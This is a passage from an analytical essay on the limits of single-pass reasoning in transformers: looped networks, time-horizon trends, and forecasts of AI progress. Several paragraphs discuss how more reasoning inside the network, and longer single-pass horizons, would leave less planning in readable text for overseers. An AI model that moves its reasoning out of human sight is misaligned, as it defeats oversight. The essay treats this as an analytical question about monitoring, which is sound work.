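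The smallest example is a network that evaluates nested expressions. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) set its weights by hand and proved that it gives the right answer at any depth of nesting. They then showed that it can learn to do so from random weights. It has 280 parameters for true-or-false formulas, 924 for arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result, and 4,416 for ListOps, a test with operations such as taking the maximum of a list.

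The network is a single layer that runs once for each level of nesting. Take the formula ((1 or 0) and (not 0)):

- It counts brackets from both ends of the text, adding one for each that opens and subtracting one for each that closes. The count is highest inside (1 or 0) and (not 0), so these are the innermost parts.
- Attention works separately within each part and brings its values to the position of its operator.
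- The feed-forward block looks up the result in a small table. Both parts come out as 1, and the rest of the formula stays as it was.
- The next run evaluates (1 and 1) and gives 1. No brackets remain, so the network stops.

Ito and colleagues trained the network on expressions nested one or two levels deep and tested it on 100 problems at each depth from 3 to 30. It solved every problem in all three tasks, including a ListOps problem more than 41,000 tokens long. Training found such a solution from all ten random starts for arithmetic and from nine of ten for each of the other two tasks. In Patil and colleagues' test, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell to 17% on arithmetic nested eight levels deep, although it had to handle whole numbers instead of only last digits.

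Looping alone did not produce this result. Ito and colleagues also trained ordinary looped transformers on the same shallow expressions, using three kinds of position encoding. Accuracy on true-or-false formulas fell to between 50% and 61% at depth 3, where guessing scores 50%. On ListOps it was between 7% and 12% at depth 10, where guessing scores 10%. Only one run in five had learned the training problems on arithmetic and ListOps, so those comparisons are weak evidence. The ListOps accuracy of another design, with roughly 500 times as many parameters as Ito and colleagues' network, fell from 67% at depth 3 to 17% at depth 10.

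### How much the designer supplies

Ito and colleagues' network generalizes perfectly partly because they built most of the algorithm into it. It works from the innermost brackets outward, keeps each part separate, and stops when no brackets remain. The network has to learn from training that opening and closing brackets count in opposite directions, and what each operator does. The inputs must be fully bracketed, and Ito and colleagues acknowledge that otherwise the network would have to infer the structure, as it would in ordinary language. They also say the method does not directly handle long addition with carrying.

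The same objection applies to the digit encodings and the tiny recursive models (TRMs). Removing attention from a TRM raised its Sudoku score from 75% to 87% but cut its maze score from 85% to zero. A design that suits a fixed 9-by-9 grid can be useless on a larger one, and a language model's designers do not know in advance which tasks users will bring.

This objection limits how far the results apply to general-purpose models, but a lack of parameters still does not explain the failures. A 280-parameter network can handle 30 levels of nesting, so the task needs very little capacity. A larger standard network that fails on it must be failing for another reason, even if the small network's architecture is of no use for other tasks.

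Looping and Canon layers are less open to the objection, since neither encodes the rules of a particular task and researchers have tested both on ordinary text. Their gains there are much smaller, such as five points on word problems with worse text prediction, or about two points on MMLU. So far, large gains have tended to come from changes specific to one task. The birth-year test is an exception, since a general change more than doubled a small model's accuracy on it.

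### Changed designs in large models

Both kinds of change appear in some large models. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a released model pretrained on 28 trillion tokens, which runs its stack of 22 layers twice. The much larger GLM-5.4, mentioned in the first section, also runs some of its layers twice. According to Allen-Zhu, two open mixture-of-experts models, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling and the 535-billion-parameter Marin, have added mixing of neighbouring tokens similar to that in Canon layers, though not in all the same places.

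It is less clear whether the leading proprietary models loop. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the resulting worry that a model doing more of its reasoning inside the network would leave less of it in readable text. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That is compatible with a standard stack or one that runs twice, but not with running a full-sized stack dozens of times for each token.

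Raschka treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours and doubts that looping would explain its shorter chains of thought, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. Astra's scores alone don't show how much any loop contributes to its reasoning. Measuring that would require comparing Astra with a matched model without the loop, as in the pairs that Allen-Zhu trained at up to 8 billion parameters.

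## What do these results let a forecaster conclude?

Forecasters seldom have matched comparisons of the strongest models, so they have to extrapolate from smaller and older ones. The same measurements, such as the addition results, can support predictions that differ by a factor of nine or more.

### One forecast worked three ways

A forecaster might use the power law that Laber and colleagues fitted to five distilled models to estimate how long a list of numbers a model with 1 trillion parameters could add up. The fitted law gives the largest of the five, with 70 billion parameters, a decay scale ν of about 364.

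If the failure threshold does not depend on size, ν stays at 364. If ν grows as N^0.69, going from 70 billion to 1 trillion parameters multiplies it by (1,000/70)^0.69, or about 6.3, to about 2,300. The 95% interval for the exponent, 0.53 to 0.85, gives a range for ν of about 1,500 to 3,500.

The second calculation counts total parameters, but a trillion-parameter model today is probably a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used 4%, roughly the share in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have 40 billion active parameters. That is fewer than the dense 70-billion-parameter model has, so if only active parameters are counted, the same law predicts a drop in ν to about 250.

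| Assumption | ν | Length at 50% accuracy | Length at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size makes no difference | 364 | 252 | 38 |
| Total parameters matter | 2,300 | 1,600 | 240 |
| Active parameters matter | 250 | 170 | 26 |

Choosing between total and active parameters changes the forecast by a factor of nine, while varying the exponent across its whole interval changes it by a factor of 2.3. The data can't show which count to use, because all five models are dense. The forecast also depends on the accuracy a user needs. Using total parameters, the forecast list length is about 240 numbers at 90% accuracy and about 1,600 at 50%.

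The forecast also goes far beyond the tests, which stopped at lists of 500 numbers and models of 70 billion parameters. The largest model's correct answers were about 9,000 tokens long for lists of 118 numbers, and doubling the list lengthened answers by 33% to 85%, depending on the task and the model. At those rates, a list of 2,300 numbers would take between 31,000 and 125,000 tokens. The tests allowed 75,000 tokens, and DeepSeek's distillation texts stopped at 32,768. A model could therefore reach the token limit, or exceed the length of the texts it was trained on, well before its error rate per number became the problem.

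Extrapolating the law outside the original model family is unsafe. If it held for the three proprietary models that Sinha and colleagues tested on long runs of lookups and additions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would imply about 120 billion parameters, Claude 4 Sonnet's about 800 billion, and GPT-5's about 8 trillion. The companies have not published the sizes, and the task is not quite the same, but a nearly 70-fold range between leading models of the same year is hard to believe. Training probably accounts for much of the difference in scores. The exponent may not carry over either. The Llama results in *The Deterministic Horizon* imply a value of about 0.24, which would put ν at only about 690 for a trillion parameters.

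### Predictions of fixed limits

Some people have publicly predicted limits and attached dates to them. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao posted *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Gao suspected that language models would keep struggling to combine facts. To pass the test, a model had to give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died. It had to be recognizable as a transformer and answer without written steps. The rules barred training it on similar combined questions or putting examples of them in the prompt.

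Ryan Greenblatt reported on the same page that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly 128 times out of 128. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did equally well, but only with ten examples in the prompt, which broke the rules, or with the question repeated five times. In late 2025, traders put the chance of a "yes" at 90%.

If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, 128 attempts show little more than one, so similar questions are a better test. Gao asked for close to 99% on those, roughly the chance of recalling both facts and adding them correctly. Opus 4.5 scored 65% on them with a plain prompt and 85% when the prompt repeated the question. The answer to the literal question is therefore yes, but the model still fell well short of Gao's standard.

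Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With 20 examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong every time. On similar questions Gemini scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 7%, so Gemini may have done well on the original partly because six is an easy number to add. Two leading models of late 2025 therefore still get most questions with the extra lookup wrong.

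Traders on the same site bet on whether a language model trained without large-number arithmetic would generalize to it by 2026. The market, Manifold's *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic*, closed as a "yes" on 6 January 2026, after its creator found that Claude Opus had no trouble with 100-digit numbers when it could reason in writing. The creator had no confirmation of what Anthropic had trained it on, and assumed that extensive training on such sums would waste money. One trader objected that GPT-5.2 has had extensive training of this kind. The result is good evidence that models can now do the arithmetic, but it does little to show that they generalized to it from shorter numbers.

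### Predictions of rapid progress

Forecasts of fast progress have failed too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of that August. The best score rose from about 64% at publication to about 75% by the deadline, roughly half the forecast gain. A reader pointed this out in the comments on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong forum thread.

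In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. On those arguments, expanding reinforcement learning and making very large training runs work could have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. By then, several developers had trained models with far more computation than GPT-4, but no large jump had followed. Progress still sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024.

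Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, seemed to make the opposite mistake. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. But METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks that long. By November, the best public models had reached about 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If the two sets are comparable, the January median was only slightly low.

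### Two trends that have separated

That November figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that the horizon of models with written reasoning and tools now doubles about every 3.6 months. The earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported an average doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

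Progress is much slower when models answer without written steps. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff applied METR's method to answers without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5's time horizon was about three minutes, and the frontier horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

| | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
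|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning and tools | about 3.6 months | about 10-fold |
| Without written steps | about 12 months | about 2-fold |

Even the fast end of the interval for single-pass reasoning, 167 days, is slower than 3.6 months (about 110 days). Part of the gap arises because the faster figure describes recent models, while the slower one covers seven years. Ward and colleagues compare their figure with an earlier METR estimate of 182 days, which makes the gap about twofold.

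Comparing growth rates is safer than comparing time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were far less stable, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

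Doubling the time horizon also takes a larger gain in ability at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The single-pass horizon is now in that 2-to-30-minute range. If the same pattern holds for tasks without written steps, each yearly doubling of the single-pass horizon represents a smaller gain in ability than a doubling at 10 or 20 hours, and the two trends are further apart than the table suggests.

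Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning in text rather than from more reasoning in a single pass. Other evidence supports this. The 2025 METR paper attributed the growth mainly to reliability and recovering from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on measures of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a test that gave models no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

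However, the gap does not show how much of the progress came from size. Size may have contributed to both trends, because a network that makes fewer errors per pass can also sustain a longer chain of written steps, as Laber and colleagues' larger models did.

A hard cap on single-pass reasoning would do little to slow the faster trend directly, because that trend depends more on how well developers can train models to use written steps and tools. Developers expanded reinforcement learning quickly from a small base, but once it takes up a large share of their computing budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget. The 3.6-month doubling time could therefore lengthen even if the architecture imposed no limit.

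### How forecasters use the limits

Researchers who doubt that scaling is enough are usually talking about a particular network trained in a particular way. The University of Chicago's account of the multiplication experiments describes a model as stuck "no matter how long it trains, or how large it scales". But the researchers who ran those experiments got a two-layer network to multiply by changing its training, so the claim doesn't justify predicting that AI systems will stay bad at multiplication. Saparov and colleagues make a similar claim about graph search, and Patil and colleagues about working memory. Laber and colleagues write only of potential limits to "naive scaling".

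*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the horizon trends themselves, comparing them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real work. At 80% reliability, the horizons that benchmarks imply for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also gives a ratio of 133 for OpenAI, but this compares the internal figure, about 12 minutes, with the benchmark horizon of the best model available on 1 September. The ratio of 33 is fairer because both figures are for the same models.

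The gap is still large, and the choice of 80% reliability probably widens it. According to tdo, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability but only 25 minutes at 80%. If one real task in ten is impossible as stated, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to the comparison, as well as the possibility that Anthropic, which has released much less data, is far ahead.

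METR's own tests support a narrower version of this doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said it was unsurprising that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

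Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes the other side in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), relying on METR's study of research at Anthropic. The study found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3), and it found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz also puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, which had overestimated progress on SWE-bench a year earlier.

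Limits on single-pass reasoning are only weak evidence in this dispute, because Mowshowitz is forecasting whole systems that can write code, run it and check the results. Naam's figures and METR's results on judgment matter more. The open question is whether gains on tasks with checkable answers will spread to work where success is hard to define.

Single-pass limits matter more for forecasts about oversight. A lasting limit would help oversight, because if a model can do little without writing, people who read its text can see most of its planning. Ward and colleagues, however, extrapolate to a single-pass horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even the slow end of their interval reaches almost 10 minutes by 2030.

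Analysts also ask how much progress would continue if computing power stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws on a 2025 study of how much computation different designs need to predict text equally well. At about 10^15 operations of training, an LSTM needed 6 times as much as a transformer. At 10^17 it needed 28 times as much, and the study extrapolates to about 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. A small-scale comparison would have badly underestimated the transformer, and such comparisons could also underestimate looped networks or Canon layers.

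By that study's estimate, better algorithms made training about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. With computation held at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months. Forethought notes that this can lower a forecast, because progress without more computing power looks slower than people thought, or raise it, because larger runs may make new algorithms worthwhile that nobody could have found at today's scale. There are no comparable measurements for reinforcement learning, so forecasters can infer little from these estimates about long chains of reasoning.

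### What to ask of a reported limit

A forecaster who reads that models fail beyond some point can check several things before building it into a prediction:

- Which resource changed between the models? Total parameters, active parameters, depth and training data can each give a different answer, as the addition forecast shows.
- Could the models write out their steps, and did they have enough room to finish? A failure with reasoning switched off is evidence about a single pass only.
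- How many sizes did the researchers compare, and over what range? A narrow range, or widely spaced problem sizes, can hide a small exponent.
- How old are the models? At a doubling time of 3.6 months, results from 18 months ago are five doublings out of date, a factor of 32 in the time horizon.
- What accuracy counts as success? In the addition forecast, the 50% and 90% thresholds differ more than sixfold.

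The table applies the first four questions to some of the limits that researchers have reported.

| Limit | What differed | Written steps | Sizes compared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of products (Patil and colleagues) | nearly everything | yes | five known, 8 to 671 billion | released models, 2024–25 |
| Lists of numbers (Laber and colleagues) | size, and partly the base model | yes, up to 75,000 tokens | five, 1.5 to 70 billion | distilled models, 2025 |
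| Graph search (Saparov and colleagues) | width | no, in the main test | four, 0.9 to 60 million | trained from scratch |
| Facts about invented people (Karmim and colleagues) | depth and width | no | three, 124 to 774 million | trained from scratch |
| Multiplication (Bai and colleagues) | layers and heads | no | two | trained from scratch |

The three studies that trained networks from scratch have the cleanest designs, but their networks are over a thousand times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Only the studies in the first two rows involve the kind of models people use, and their results conflict on whether size matters. None of the five studies includes a model released in 2026.
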